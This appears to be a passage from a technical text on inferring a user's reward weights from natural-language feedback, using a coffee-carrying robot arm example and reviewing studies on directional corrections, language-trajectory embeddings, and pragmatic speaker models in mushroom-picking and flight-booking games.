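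The owner should be able to see and remove whatever the software stores. This is easiest with a written rule, such as "keep away from the laptop when carrying a full mug". A change to a feature weight is also reversible if the software records which remark caused it. If a correction was used to retrain a policy, the developers may have to restore an earlier version to remove it, which would also remove everything else the robot had learned since.

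## Turning "farther" and "slower" into constraints on the weights

When the software keeps a correction, it must work out what the words imply about the weights. "Farther from the laptop" and "slower" are *comparative corrections*, in which the user asks for more or less of something than the last trajectory had. They don't specify an amount, so they can rule out some values for a weight but can't determine its exact value.

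### Two readings of "farther"

Suppose the coffee arm has taken the direct path and its owner says "farther from the laptop". Let Δφ stand for the change in features from that path to one she would like better. The change is worth w · Δφ to her, so

w · Δφ > 0

The resulting constraint depends on which changes the software includes in Δφ. On the *single-feature reading*, she wants the distance to increase by some amount δ > 0 while everything else stays the same. Then Δφ is (δ, 0, 0), and the condition becomes w_d δ > 0, where w_d is the weight on distance. So w_d must be positive, whatever the size of δ.

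On the *whole-path reading*, she approves a specific new path, including its side effects. Suppose the arm offers a path that gains 0.3 in distance and loses 0.2 in speed, and she accepts it. With w_s for the weight on speed, the condition is

0.3 w_d − 0.2 w_s > 0

so w_d must be more than two thirds of w_s. The choice between the direct path and the detour had the same threshold, because this new path is exactly halfway between them.

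The table applies both readings to the three possible users from the first section.

| Possible user | Weights (distance, speed, height) | Value of 0.3 more distance alone | Value of the new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a hurry | 1, 2, −1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Protective of the laptop | 2, 2, −1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Dislikes fast motion | 0, −1, −1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The single-feature reading rules out the user who dislikes fast motion, because she does not value extra distance. It keeps the user in a hurry, who would like more distance if it took no extra time. The whole-path reading rules out the user in a hurry but keeps the one who dislikes fast motion, who likes the new path only because it is slower. If the owner asks for more distance and then accepts the slower path, only the protective user fits both.

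Each condition rules out half of the possible weights. On a graph of w_d against w_s, the points where w · Δφ is zero form a straight line through the origin, and only the weights on one side of it satisfy the condition. With more features, the line becomes a flat surface called a *hyperplane*, and each side is a *half-space*. The lines for these two readings are 34 degrees apart, so about 19 per cent of the possible directions of the weights satisfy one reading's condition but not the other's.

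On its own, a word like "farther" or "slower" supports only the single-feature reading, because a user who has seen only the direct path can't have approved the side effects of a different path. The whole-path reading becomes reasonable once the arm has shown her the new path and she has accepted it.

On the single-feature reading, the owner could say "farther" every morning for a month, and that would still show only that w_d is positive. Her reactions to different whole paths can narrow down the trade-off. Suppose the arm later replaces the detour with the wide, slow path, which gains another 0.2 in distance and loses another 0.3 in speed, and she asks for the detour back. Then 0.2 w_d − 0.3 w_s is negative, so w_d is less than 1.5 times w_s. Combined with her earlier approval, this puts w_d between 0.67 and 1.5 times w_s.

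A strict cut is risky because a single misheard word can remove the correct weights for good. The Boltzmann-rational model gives a softer version:

P(she prefers the new path) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w · Δφ))

With β = 5, the user in a hurry would accept the slower path 38 per cent of the time, and the other two would accept it 73 per cent of the time. Her acceptance therefore makes it less likely that she is the user in a hurry, but does not rule it out.

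### Using a direction without an amount

A physical push has a size as well as a direction, and the size can mislead. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) explains why this gets worse as a robot improves. Suppose the owner's ideal distance is 0.5, and being slightly too far away bothers her as much as being slightly too close. "Farther" is the correct direction whether the arm is at 0.2 or 0.45. But at 0.2, any correction that adds less than 0.6 is an improvement, while at 0.45, only corrections that add less than 0.1 are, so she can easily overshoot.

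The method uses only the direction of a correction. The software keeps a region of weights that could still be correct, picks a guess inside it, and plans the best motion for that guess. The person then indicates which way the motion should change, such as "go left". The software converts this into a linear inequality on the weights, discards the part of the region that violates it, and picks a new guess from what remains.

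The cut always passes through the current guess because the robot's motion is already the best one for the guessed weights, and a tiny change in any direction would make almost no difference under those weights. If the person says a change would help, her true weights must lie on one side of the cut. When the guess is near the middle of the region, each correction therefore removes a large part of the region.

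Jin and colleagues prove that the guesses converge on the true weights if the corrections point in a direction that improves the motion. People sometimes get the direction wrong, so the software can average several corrections before making a cut. In two games with human participants and an experiment with a real quadrotor, the method succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections than earlier methods that used the size of a correction.

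The guarantee also assumes that the feature list is complete. The corrections in this work change the robot's controls, such as a car's steering angle. But "farther from the laptop" names a feature, so the software would first have to work out which control changes increase that distance.

### Why she mentioned the laptop

The owner could have commented on the arm's speed, but she mentioned the laptop. If people mention the improvement that would be worth most to them, her choice of topic implies

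w_d g_d ≥ w_s g_s

where g_d and g_s are the gains in distance and speed that she thinks the arm could make. Suppose the arm could gain 0.3 in distance or 0.1 in speed. Her remark then implies only that w_d is at least a third of w_s. Even the user in a hurry, who cares twice as much about speed as about distance, would mention the laptop, because the extra distance is worth 0.3 to her and the extra speed 0.2. A large fault can explain the remark as well as a large weight.

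If the possible gains were reversed, with 0.1 in distance and 0.3 in speed, the same remark would imply that w_d is at least three times w_s. So when a person complains about a small fault and doesn't mention a bigger one, the complaint is much stronger evidence about the weights than a complaint about a glaring fault.

The software can calculate which improvements its planner could achieve, but the owner may have a different idea of what is possible. If she thinks the arm is already moving as fast as it can, her silence about speed is no evidence that she doesn't care about it.

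One way round this is to show her two trajectories, so that the software knows exactly how they differ, and ask her which feature mattered most. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added this question to ordinary comparisons between two trajectories. They modelled the answer as

P(feature f) ∝ exp(β w_f |Δφ_f|)

where |Δφ_f| is the size of the difference in feature f. With β = 5 and differences of 0.3 in distance and 0.1 in speed, the user in a hurry would name distance 62 per cent of the time and the protective user 88 per cent, if those were the only two features. Naming distance is therefore mild evidence for the protective user.

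As printed, the formula works only for features that the person wants more of. The coffee arm's owner has a negative weight on height, so under the formula a large difference in height would make her *less* likely to name height, even if it was her main reason. The designer could fix this by using the absolute value of the weight or by redefining the feature as closeness to the table.

Basu and colleagues tested the method on driving styles, with seven features such as speed and distance to other cars. In simulations with 20 different sets of true weights, the software learned the weights faster with the extra question, even when the simulated users sometimes gave wrong answers. Ten students then answered 20 queries of each type. In ten new traffic situations, they chose the driving learned with the extra question 74 per cent of the time.

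The extra answers may not explain the whole improvement. In a pilot study, people also made more accurate comparisons when they had to name a feature, with an estimated β of 5.65 compared with 1.6. The researchers suggest this could be because their software selected pairs of trajectories that differed in only a few features, which made the comparisons easier.

Allowing "I don't know" helped in a simulation with one set of true weights. After 40 queries, the probability of those weights was 0.016 when users could skip the question about features and 0.012 when they couldn't. But when the software also tried to predict which questions users would skip, the probability fell to 0.003. The researchers had expected this more accurate model of the user to help, and they suspect it interfered with how the software selected questions.

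Peng, Sun and colleagues also combine comparisons with questions about features. Their approach covers users who specify which features matter and users who don't.

### An utterance as a direction between trajectories

People usually volunteer a remark without seeing two trajectories or choosing from a list of features. Yang and colleagues, who ran the path-editing experiment in the previous section, also developed a way to learn a reward from such remarks, using both the direction of change the remark asks for and what the speaker chose to mention.

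The method begins with training data that contains no preferences. Each example consists of two trajectories, A and B, and a sentence describing a difference between them, such as "move faster" if B is faster. A neural network turns each trajectory's camera images and arm readings into a list of numbers, φ. A language model called T5 turns the sentence into a list of the same length, ψ. The network learns the features in φ, whereas the coffee arm's features were written by hand.

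Training adjusts both networks to reduce the *alignment loss*:

L_align = −log sigmoid(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A))

The sigmoid function converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the sentence points in the same direction as the change from A to B (0.13 when the product inside the brackets is 2) and large when it points the opposite way (2.13 when the product is −2). After training, "move faster" points toward faster trajectories, though the direction was wrong for about one in six test examples.

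Another term in the loss keeps the length of each sentence's vector close to 1 and the length of each trajectory's vector at or below 1. Because all sentence vectors have nearly the same length, the software can distinguish "slightly faster" from "much faster" only if their vectors point in different directions.

To learn someone's reward, the software shows her one trajectory and asks for a comment. It adds the comment's direction to the trajectory to get an *imagined improved trajectory*:

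φ̂ = φ + ψ

This trajectory is a point in the learned space where the improved version ought to lie. No robot has to carry it out, and it may not even be possible. A separate neural network, r, estimates the reward at any point in that space and is trained with two losses.

The *explicit loss* encodes the request itself, that the improved trajectory is better than the original:

L_explicit = −log [exp r(φ̂) / (exp r(φ̂) + exp r(φ))]

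The *implicit loss* captures what the person chose to comment on. The software draws other sentences from a stored collection and predicts the trajectory each would have produced. If the person said "move farther from the stove", one alternative might be "move faster". The loss has the same form as the explicit one, but it compares the trajectory the person asked for with those she could have asked for instead. The software averages these losses over all the remarks so far.

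If the reward were a weighted sum, these losses would nearly reduce to the two inferences above. The explicit loss would favour weights for which w · ψ is positive, as in the single-feature reading. The important difference is in the implicit loss, which would favour weights for which w · ψ is larger than w · ψ′ for another sentence ψ′. Since all sentence vectors have about the same length, this comparison assumes that every request offers the same amount of improvement.

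For the coffee arm, that would make "farther" evidence that w_d is greater than w_s, but the gains of 0.3 and 0.1 only imply that w_d is at least a third of w_s. The remark would also count as evidence that the user is not in a hurry, even though a user in a hurry would have said the same thing. A neural network can learn that a change is worth more from some starting points than from others, but the loss still compares steps of equal length.

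### Tests with simulated users and ten people

Yang and colleagues tried the method on two simulated robot arms. One had to pick up a cube near a bottle, and its trajectories varied in height, speed, distance from each object and how well the arm lifted the cube. The other had to press a button, and its trajectories varied in height, speed and distance from the button. For each arm, GPT-3.5 expanded short hand-written lists for these features into more than 600 training sentences.

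The simulated users had hidden feature weights and tended to mention the feature with the largest product of weight and remaining gap, so their feedback depended on the size of the gap even though the learner didn't take it into account. A comparison learner received only choices between two trajectories. In both tasks, the learner with language needed fewer queries to predict the user's preferences accurately. It also found the trajectory with the highest true reward sooner, especially in the button task.

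In an *ablation study*, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, using both losses worked better than using either alone. This suggests that the speaker's choice of topic added useful information to the request, despite the assumption of equal improvements, but can't replace it.

Ten people then taught a real robot arm to take a spoon from a hook without passing over a pan on a stove. Each person answered 20 queries with typed remarks and 20 by choosing between two trajectories, and half of them started with each method. After every five queries, they rated the trajectory that the software currently ranked highest.

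| Measure | Typed remarks | Choices between two trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Found it time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Found it adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Found it convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

People rated language 23.9 per cent higher on average in a survey whose topics included how quickly the robot adapted and how much they trusted it. They also answered 11.3 per cent faster with language, even though they had to type, because they watched only one trajectory per query. Their response times varied more than with choices, and most people still found choices more convenient.

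Ratings of the learned trajectories were also higher overall with language (p < 0.05), but they fell between the fifth and tenth queries. One suggested explanation is that, with so few people, the average after five queries may have been too high by chance. Another is that people may have been more lenient early on, because after five queries they had watched only five trajectories with the language method and ten with the other.

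The study is a fair test of whether people can teach a robot this way, but a weaker test of whether the robot learns their own preferences. The instructions gave participants the goals of picking up the spoon and avoiding the pan, and left only the speed up to them. The instructions also suggested remarks such as "move faster" and "avoid the pan better", which closely match the features behind the training sentences. Someone who says "be careful around that stove" names an object but doesn't say which feature should change or in which direction.

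### Choosing which trajectory to show

In the original method, the software showed people trajectories chosen at random, and it would learn very little from some of them. If the arm could gain 0.3 in distance and 0.1 in speed, both the user in a hurry and the protective user would ask for more distance. A slower path can reveal which user is speaking. If the arm could gain 0.4 in distance and 0.3 in speed, the user in a hurry would say "faster", because the speed is worth 0.6 to her and the distance only 0.4. The protective user would still say "farther", because the distance is worth 0.8 to her and the speed 0.6.

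Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, the journal version of the work, added a way to select such trajectories. The software looks for the trajectory Q with the largest value of

H(l | Q) − E[H(l | Q, w)]

H measures uncertainty, and l is the remark the person might make. The left-hand term is the software's uncertainty about what she will say. The right-hand term is the uncertainty that would remain if her weights were known, averaged over the possible weights and remarks. The difference is large when people with different weights would say different things and each could easily decide what to say.

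To estimate these probabilities, the software assumes that people favour remarks that point from the shown trajectory towards the best one for their weights:

P(l | Q, w) ∝ ψ · (φ* − φ)

where φ* is that best trajectory. This accounts for the size of a fault, because a remark about distance becomes less likely as the arm approaches the distance the person prefers. However, the software uses this model only to select trajectories. When it trains the reward network, it still uses the losses that treat every remark as a step of the same length.

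In simulation, selecting trajectories this way helped the software learn faster than showing random ones, and both language methods outperformed comparisons. With comparisons, the software got better at predicting the simulated users' choices in general, but the trajectory it considered best got worse. Of the selection methods Hirota and colleagues tried, theirs led to the best preference predictions in both tasks, but the software found a good trajectory only slightly faster with it in the button task and about equally fast in the cube task.

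Another ten people used the real arm with both random and selected trajectories. Survey scores were 8.31 per cent higher on average with selected ones, but the improvement in their ratings of the learned trajectories was not statistically significant. There were only 32 trajectories to choose from, and each person saw 20 per method, so random selection covered much of the set. This study can't show how much selecting trajectories would help a robot with thousands of possible ones.

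### "Slower", "far enough" and "not that far"

The word "slower" indicates a direction but doesn't specify a target speed. If the arm's speed is 0.9 and the owner says "slower", the single-feature reading makes the weight on speed negative. The reward, a weighted sum of the features, then rises with every further reduction in speed if the other features stay the same. The arm earns the most reward by moving as slowly as it can while still delivering the coffee, although the owner may have wanted a speed of 0.6.

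Distance has the same problem. *Satiation* is economists' term for the point where more of something adds no value. A linear reward with a positive weight on distance never reaches satiation. The arm can still stop short of the maximum distance if going farther would slow it too much, as it does when the protective user's weights make it choose the detour over the wide path. But where it stops depends on the layout. On a larger table, where the arm could reach a distance of 1.0 without slowing down any more, the same weights would make it go that far.

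Reversals cause more trouble. Suppose the owner says "farther" when the arm is at 0.2 and "not that far" when it is at 0.8. On the single-feature reading, w_d must be both positive and negative, so if each correction strictly rules out weights, none remain. If the software instead adds 1 to the weight for "farther" and subtracts 1 for "not that far", the weight returns to its original value, the arm goes back to 0.2, and she has to start again.

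The two remarks are compatible if the reward can rise and then fall. One solution is to add the square of the distance as another feature, so that the part of the reward that depends on the distance d becomes

a d + b d²

The reward is still a weighted sum, with weights a and b to learn. As the distance d increases, the reward changes at a rate of a + 2bd. The remark at 0.2 therefore means a + 0.4b is positive, and the remark at 0.8 means a + 1.6b is negative. Both can hold only if b is negative, so the reward peaks at d = −a / (2b), between 0.2 and 0.8.

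Each remark still cuts the space of weights in half, but the remarks now narrow down the ideal distance. If the arm tries 0.5 next and keeps trying the middle of the remaining range, three more remarks shrink the range from 0.6 to less than 0.08. The software must record where the arm was when she made each remark, because "farther" implies something different at 0.2 than at 0.5.

"That's too far" suggests that the reward should peak at the owner's ideal distance and fall beyond it, which a squared feature allows. "That's far enough" suggests that she stops caring once the mug is that far away, so a feature that levels off, such as the smaller of d and 0.5, fits better. The designer has to allow for the shape in advance, or the software has to detect that its current features can't explain what she says.

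Yang and colleagues' neural network can represent a peak without extra features, but the trajectories they imagine from feedback can still overshoot it. In their learned space, each trajectory is a vector of length at most 1 and each sentence is a vector of length about 1, so a single remark can move the imagined trajectory as far as the distance from the centre of the space to its edge. If the person wanted only a small change, the network may be trained to prefer a trajectory she would dislike. Jin and colleagues identified a similar problem with oversized physical corrections, and they also warn that constructing the trajectory a person supposedly intended can distort what the robot learns. A safer interpretation of "farther" would be that a small step in that direction is an improvement.

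Even with a suitable feature, "not that far" doesn't always reveal an ideal distance. The owner may like the extra distance but dislike how long the detour takes. In that case, the weight on distance should stay positive, and the software should learn more about the trade-off with speed. To check, the arm could move faster on the next run while keeping its distance at 0.8. If she still says "not that far", the distance itself is probably the problem.

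## Inferring weights from the speaker's choice of words

When the coffee arm's owner says "farther from the laptop", part of the evidence is that she didn't say "faster". The learner by Yang and colleagues makes some use of this by comparing her request with sentences from a stored collection. A *speaker model* takes the idea further. It gives the probability that a person with particular weights would choose each of the things she could say, and Bayes' rule then works backwards from what she did say:

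P(w | u) ∝ P(u | w) × P(w)

Here u is the utterance and w is the list of weights. Software that learns this way is called a *pragmatic listener*. The pragmatic learner in the chat game used two fixed rules about brevity and relevance. With a speaker model, such inferences follow instead from an assumption about what the speaker is trying to achieve.

### From "some of the cookies" to rewards

Most speaker models follow the *Rational Speech Acts* framework from cognitive science, which has three layers. A *literal listener* knows only what words mean. A *speaker* chooses words for their effect on the literal listener. A *pragmatic listener* infers why the speaker chose those words. If Alice says "I ate some of the cookies", a literal listener can't rule out that she ate them all, because "some" would still be true. But if she had, "all" would have been more precise, so a pragmatic listener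 concludes that some are left.

The speaker's choice has the same form as the Boltzmann-rational model, with utterances in place of trajectories:

P(u | w) = exp(β U(u, w)) / Σ exp(β U(u′, w))

The sum runs over everything the speaker might have said, and U measures how well an utterance serves her purpose. In most work on the framework, her purpose is to inform, so U is high when the literal listener ends up believing the truth. In *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), the speaker instead chooses the words that will earn the listener the most reward.

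### Why a guide gives instructions or descriptions

In the example, a guide advises tourists on picking mushrooms. A mushroom's value is the sum of its colour (green +2, red 0, blue −2) and its texture (spotted +1, solid 0, striped −1), which makes nine kinds. Each patch has three different kinds, and a tourist picks one mushroom per patch. The guide sees only the current patch. The *horizon*, H, is the number of patches where the tourist will use the guide's advice, including the current one.

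The guide can name a mushroom to take or state the value of one feature. A literal listener follows an instruction if that mushroom is in the patch, and otherwise picks at random. After a description, it uses the stated value for that feature, treats the others as unknown with an average of zero, and chooses by a Boltzmann rule with β = 3. The guide weighs the patch in view against the later ones:

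U = (1/H) U_present + (1 − 1/H) U_future

U_present is the reward she expects the tourist to earn in the current patch, and U_future is the average of that reward over all 84 possible patches. The table applies these rules to a patch with a spotted red mushroom (+1), a solid blue one (−2) and a striped blue one (−3).

| What the guide could say | This patch (H = 1) | Average later patch | H = 2 | H = 4 | H = 10 |
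|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red mushroom" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| "Green is +2" | −1.33 | 1.28 | −0.03 | 0.62 | 1.02 |

The instruction is perfect for this patch, but only a third of all patches contain a spotted red mushroom, and in the rest the tourist has to guess. "Blue is −2" is almost as good here and remains useful in later patches. "Green is +2" doesn't help here because nothing is green, but it is the best general advice and becomes the most useful of the three when the horizon is nine patches or more.

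Simulations over all 84 starting patches showed the same shift from instructions to descriptions. Descriptions did nearly as well as instructions even at a horizon of one, because a single feature is often enough to identify the best of three mushrooms. In patches with five mushrooms, instructions had a larger advantage at short horizons.

This guide is helpful but not always truthful. In the patch above, the tourist earns only 0.68 after hearing the true statement "Spotted is +1", because a listener with β = 3 still sometimes picks a blue mushroom. The false statement "Spotted is +2" raises the reward to 0.98, so a guide who cares only about the tourist's reward will exaggerate.

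### What happens when the listener gets the horizon wrong

A pragmatic listener uses this model in reverse to infer which weights would have led the guide to give an instruction, whereas a literal listener learns nothing about the weights from it. The pragmatic listener's inference depends on how far ahead the guide was thinking.

Suppose the listener is unsure whether the guide values green at +2 and red at 0, as in the game, or the reverse. All the other values are the same. The guide chooses among the three messages in the table and "Red is +2", with β = 3, and says "Take the spotted red mushroom."

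If the guide is thinking only of this patch, spotted red is the best choice under both sets of values. A guide who prefers green would give this instruction 34 per cent of the time, and one who prefers red 35 per cent, so the listener learns almost nothing about her colour preference. If she is thinking ten patches ahead, the figures are 6 and 14 per cent. Both are lower because naming one mushroom is then a poor way to teach, but it works better when that mushroom is the most valuable of all nine, as spotted red is for the guide who prefers red.

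Now suppose she really prefers green and was thinking only of the patch in front of her. The next patch has a solid red mushroom (0), a striped red one (−1) and a solid green one (+2). The table shows how different listeners would do on their own.

| Listener | Probability that she prefers red | Average reward in the next patch |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | No inference | 0.33 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 50% | 0.92 |
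| Pragmatic, assumes H = 10 | 70% | 0.11 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 55% | 0.66 |

The listener that assumes a horizon of ten overgeneralises advice about one patch to mushrooms everywhere, so it usually takes the solid red one. The literal listener finds no spotted red mushroom and picks at random, which works better.

The listener in the last row treats the horizon as another unknown and adds up the possibilities:

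P(w | u) ∝ P(w) Σ P(u | w, H) P(H)

The sum runs over the possible horizons, here one and ten, which start out equally likely. Guides who think far ahead seldom give instructions, so hearing an instruction raises the probability of the short horizon to 77 per cent. The long horizon then has little influence on what the listener concludes about red. A description would instead make the long horizon more likely and lead the listener to generalise more widely.

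Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, simulated listeners that misjudge the speaker's horizon. The speaker's horizon was always one, while the listener assumed a horizon from one to ten. The pragmatic listener did worse than the literal one when it assumed too long a horizon. A listener that considered six possible horizons made more cautious inferences and avoided this loss, but a listener that knew the true horizon did better still.

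If the coffee arm's owner said "Go round the other side", that would suggest a short horizon, while "I don't like drinks near electronics" would suggest a long one.

### Ninety-nine mushroom guides

Sumers and colleagues then asked people to play the guide. They recruited 119 participants on Prolific and kept the 99 who passed tests of comprehension and attention. Each advised 28 tourists, who would visit the visible patch and then zero, one or three unknown patches. The participants picked their messages from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions, so the 2,772 utterances aren't free-form language. The participants never saw what the tourists did with their advice.

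The participants mostly chose instructions when the tourist had only one patch to visit, and descriptions when there were more. More than nine in ten participants used both. Instructions made up 43 per cent of all messages, compared with 6 per cent of episodes in the chat game, where people could comment on a level only after it ended.

The researchers gave the messages to several listeners and calculated how much each would earn in an average patch, where the maximum is 1.75. They also let each listener keep learning by trial and error for 25 choices and measured its *regret*, the total reward it lost by not always taking the best mushroom.

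| Listener | Average reward | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, told the true H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Inferring the horizon worked about as well as knowing it. It did better on reward and worse on regret, both by tiny but statistically significant margins. The researchers set the speaker's β to 3 because that value gave the best results on these same messages, which slightly favors the pragmatic listeners. But the listener that infers the horizon earned at least 0.85 at every setting they tried, so its lead over the literal listener doesn't depend on that choice.

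The damage from assuming too long a horizon did not show up in these averages, since even the listener that always assumed four patches beat the literal one. This test was milder than the simulation because the longest assumed horizon was four instead of ten, and the average includes tourists who actually had four patches to visit.

Pragmatic reasoning raised the average reward by 0.42 for the 1,203 instructions but lowered it by 0.07 for the 1,569 descriptions. It can add more to instructions, because a literal listener learns nothing from them about other mushrooms. With descriptions, the pragmatic listener corrected for exaggeration, but participants almost always stated the true value. On hearing "Spotted is +1", for example, the listener gave substantial probability to other values, including +2. The attention test may have contributed to this accuracy among participants, because it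 excluded people who picked the true value of a feature in fewer than seven of eight trials. Sumers and colleagues suggest modeling a speaker who cares about both truth and reward.

### A speaker who wants a flight and has preferences

People booking a flight choose their own words, and one sentence may both ask for a flight and reveal a preference. The speaker model by Lin and colleagues combines the two:

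P(u | w) = α P_action(u | w) + (1 − α) P_reward(u | w)

P_action is the probability that the speaker would use these words to get the best flight on offer. P_reward is the probability that she would use them to describe her preferences, whatever flights were available. The share α measures how much she cares about the current booking. Lin and colleagues set it to 0.5.

In their example of the traveller who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight", that flight is also expensive. Suppose the software considers only two explanations, that she likes JetBlue or that she likes expensive flights, and finds them equally likely at first. Both make this flight the best choice, so P_action is the same for each, say 0.5. But someone who likes JetBlue is more likely to mention the airline, so P_reward might be 0.8 for her and 0.2 for someone who likes expensive flights. The two likelihoods are

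likes JetBlue: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65

likes expensive flights: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35

They happen to add up to one, so the probability that she likes JetBlue is 65 per cent. A learner that used only which flight she wanted would stay at 50 per cent, and one that used only her description would go to 80 per cent.

The choice of flight becomes informative when the options change. Suppose that next month the JetBlue flight is the cheapest one, and she again asks for "the JetBlue flight". Someone who liked expensive flights would not want it, so under that explanation P_action falls to zero and the likelihood falls to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The probability that she likes JetBlue rises to 92 per cent. A learner with only the action term would go from 50 to 100 per cent and could never recover if it had misheard her. The descriptive term allows recovery by keeping the probability of the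 other explanation above zero.

### The flight-booking test

Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 utterances from 813 games between pairs of workers on Mechanical Turk. One player, the customer, received hidden weights for eight flight features, such as airline and price. In each round, both players saw three flights and the customer sent a message. The other player, the assistant, could then book a flight or ask for another message. A correct booking earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100, and asking for another message lost 20. Customers therefore had a reason to say things that would still be useful in later rounds.

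The researchers tested the models by giving them the customers' messages and then 1,000 new sets of three flights. Accuracy is the share of sets in which the customer's best flight scored highest under the learned weights. Random guessing would be about 33 per cent accurate.

| Model | Accuracy on unseen flights |
|---|---|
| Action and reward together | 59.1% |
| Reward description only | 57.8% |
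| Action only | 52.8% |
| Words straight to weights, two versions | 53.6% and 52.7% |
| Knows three of the eight weights exactly | 60.2% |

Adding the action term to the reward description improves accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. The difference is statistically significant overall, but when the researchers separated the results by number of messages, it was significant only after five or more. They explain that customers tended to repeat the same extreme preferences, while each new choice of flight gave some information about all eight features.

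The models that map words directly to weights are a better test of whether it helps to model the speaker's choice of words. They use similar components but don't calculate how likely each message would be compared with the alternatives. They scored 4 to 5 points below the reward-only model, so modelling the choice of words mattered more here than adding the action term.

All these figures come from the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the players understood each other best. Messages from less skilful pairs would probably be harder to learn from. The customers were also describing weights the game had given them, and Lin and colleagues suggest studying people's real preferences next.

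The share α is similar to 1/H in the mushroom model, and an α of 0.5 would correspond to a horizon of two. But in the flight model, a message is likely if it serves *either* of the speaker's aims well. The mushroom guide averages the two aims before choosing, so a message that is terrible for the current patch needs a large later benefit to make up for it.

The flight model also uses the same α for every message. The action-only model did better on short requests such as "the cheaper the better", and the reward-only model did better on long explanations such as "i would never fly with delta and american". Always choosing the better of the two models for each message would raise accuracy to 62.9 per cent. Inferring α for each message, as the mushroom listener infers the horizon, might capture some of this gain. Some messages would still be ambiguous, such as "i like the cheap jetblue flight",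 which could state a taste or just identify the flight.

### The alternatives, the speaker and the cost

The designer of a speaker model has to choose a list of things the person might have said instead. In the mushroom game, the menus provided this list. Lin and colleagues used short messages from their training data and left out any with digits, although one customer had asked for "the flight that is $64".

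The choice of phrases on the list affects what the software learns. In the JetBlue example, the figures of 0.8 and 0.2 come from assuming that she could mention either the airline or the price, and that she is four times as likely to mention the one she cares about. Suppose the list has three phrases for an expensive flight, such as "the pricey one", but only one for JetBlue. If each phrase for what she cares about is four times as likely as each of the others, the JetBlue phrase now has a probability of 4/7 for someone who likes JetBlue and 1/13 for someone who likes expensive flights. On the descriptive term alone, adding the two synonyms raises the probability that she likes JetBlue from 80 to 88 per cent. Grouping phrases with the same meaning would prevent this, but the software would need a way to identify them.

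People are not ideal speakers either. They forget to mention things, repeat themselves and say whatever comes to mind. With a large β, the software treats every omission as strong evidence. If the coffee arm's owner never mentions height, it may conclude that she doesn't care about height, although she might not have noticed it. A smaller β weakens these inferences, including the correct ones. In the mushroom study, even careful, cooperative speakers broke an assumption of the model by being more truthful than it predicted. Sumers and colleagues also cite earlier work that found it safest to assume that a person is not trying to teach.

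The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of features. The mushroom game has six features with five possible values each, which gives 15,625 sets of weights, and the software has to score every message at every horizon for each set. The flight game has eight features with five values each, which gives 390,625 sets, so Lin and colleagues sampled from the possibilities. Fifteen features would give about 30 billion. Predicting what the listener would do after each possible remark also takes more computation for a robot arm, which needs a whole trajectory planned, than for a tourist who makes just one choice per patch.

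### Language models as speakers

A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so it can serve as the speaker model without a hand-written list of alternatives. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports, citing earlier tests, that pretrained models often fail to infer a user's hidden preferences, so asking the model directly what the user wants, though simpler, may be unreliable. The paper adds that suitable training can make a model's choices look Bayesian but does not guarantee that the model follows the steps of Bayesian inference internally.

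*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model as the speaker model in a shopping assistant and a simulated household robot. The software keeps a list of possible goals in plain English, such as "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles". For each goal, it prompts the language model to role-play a person with that goal and measures the probability the model assigns to the user's actual words. "I'd like something sweet" is more probable from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles. These probabilities replace P(u | w) in Bayes' rule, but the result is a belief about goals rather than feature weights.

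The list also includes a person with no stated goal. If that person best explains the user's words, the software prompts the model for new goals. This gives it a way to detect that the right explanation is missing, which the mushroom and flight models lack.

On a set of multiple-choice questions, Llama 3 8B matched the wording to the right goal 94.4 per cent of the time and the larger 70B version did so 88.3 per cent of the time, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better speaker model. In the full tests, where language models played the users, the method beat a version that tracked goals without calculating these probabilities. But human raters saw no significant improvement over giving a language model the whole conversation with no list of goals. The method also needs a separate calculation for every goal after every message, and Ma and colleagues describe language models as expensive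 and slow.

In their later version, *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), Ma, Qu and colleagues drop the speaker model and instead ask a language model which of two sets of goals fits the conversation better. They then rank the sets by their wins and losses. This works with models whose word probabilities aren't available, but it relies on the language model's judgement of what the user wants, which the speaker model was meant to avoid.

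Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, kept the speaker model and combined it with the learner's own observations. Their program had to work out the rules of ten simple video games, including what earned points and what killed the player. It kept 20 candidate sets of rules and scored each by how well it explained both what had happened in the game and the advice of an earlier player:

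P(rules | experience, advice) ∝ P(experience | rules) × P(advice | rules) × P(rules)

To compute the middle term, the program gave Llama 3.1 70B a set of rules and asked it to write advice for a future player. The program then read off the probability that the model would write the exact advice the program had received. For example, "Avoid yellow at all cost!" is more probable under rules in which yellow kills the player.

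Advice from human players reduced the median number of attempts the program needed from 2.5 to 1.25. For people who read the same advice, the median fell from 4 to 2.25. When the language model played the games on its own, it did not learn significantly better with the advice in its prompt than without it. This is good evidence for separating the speaker model from the rest of the learner, although game rules are much easier to check against experience than a person's preferences. When a message wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous, the program avoided them for three rounds, as did a human player who had read it.

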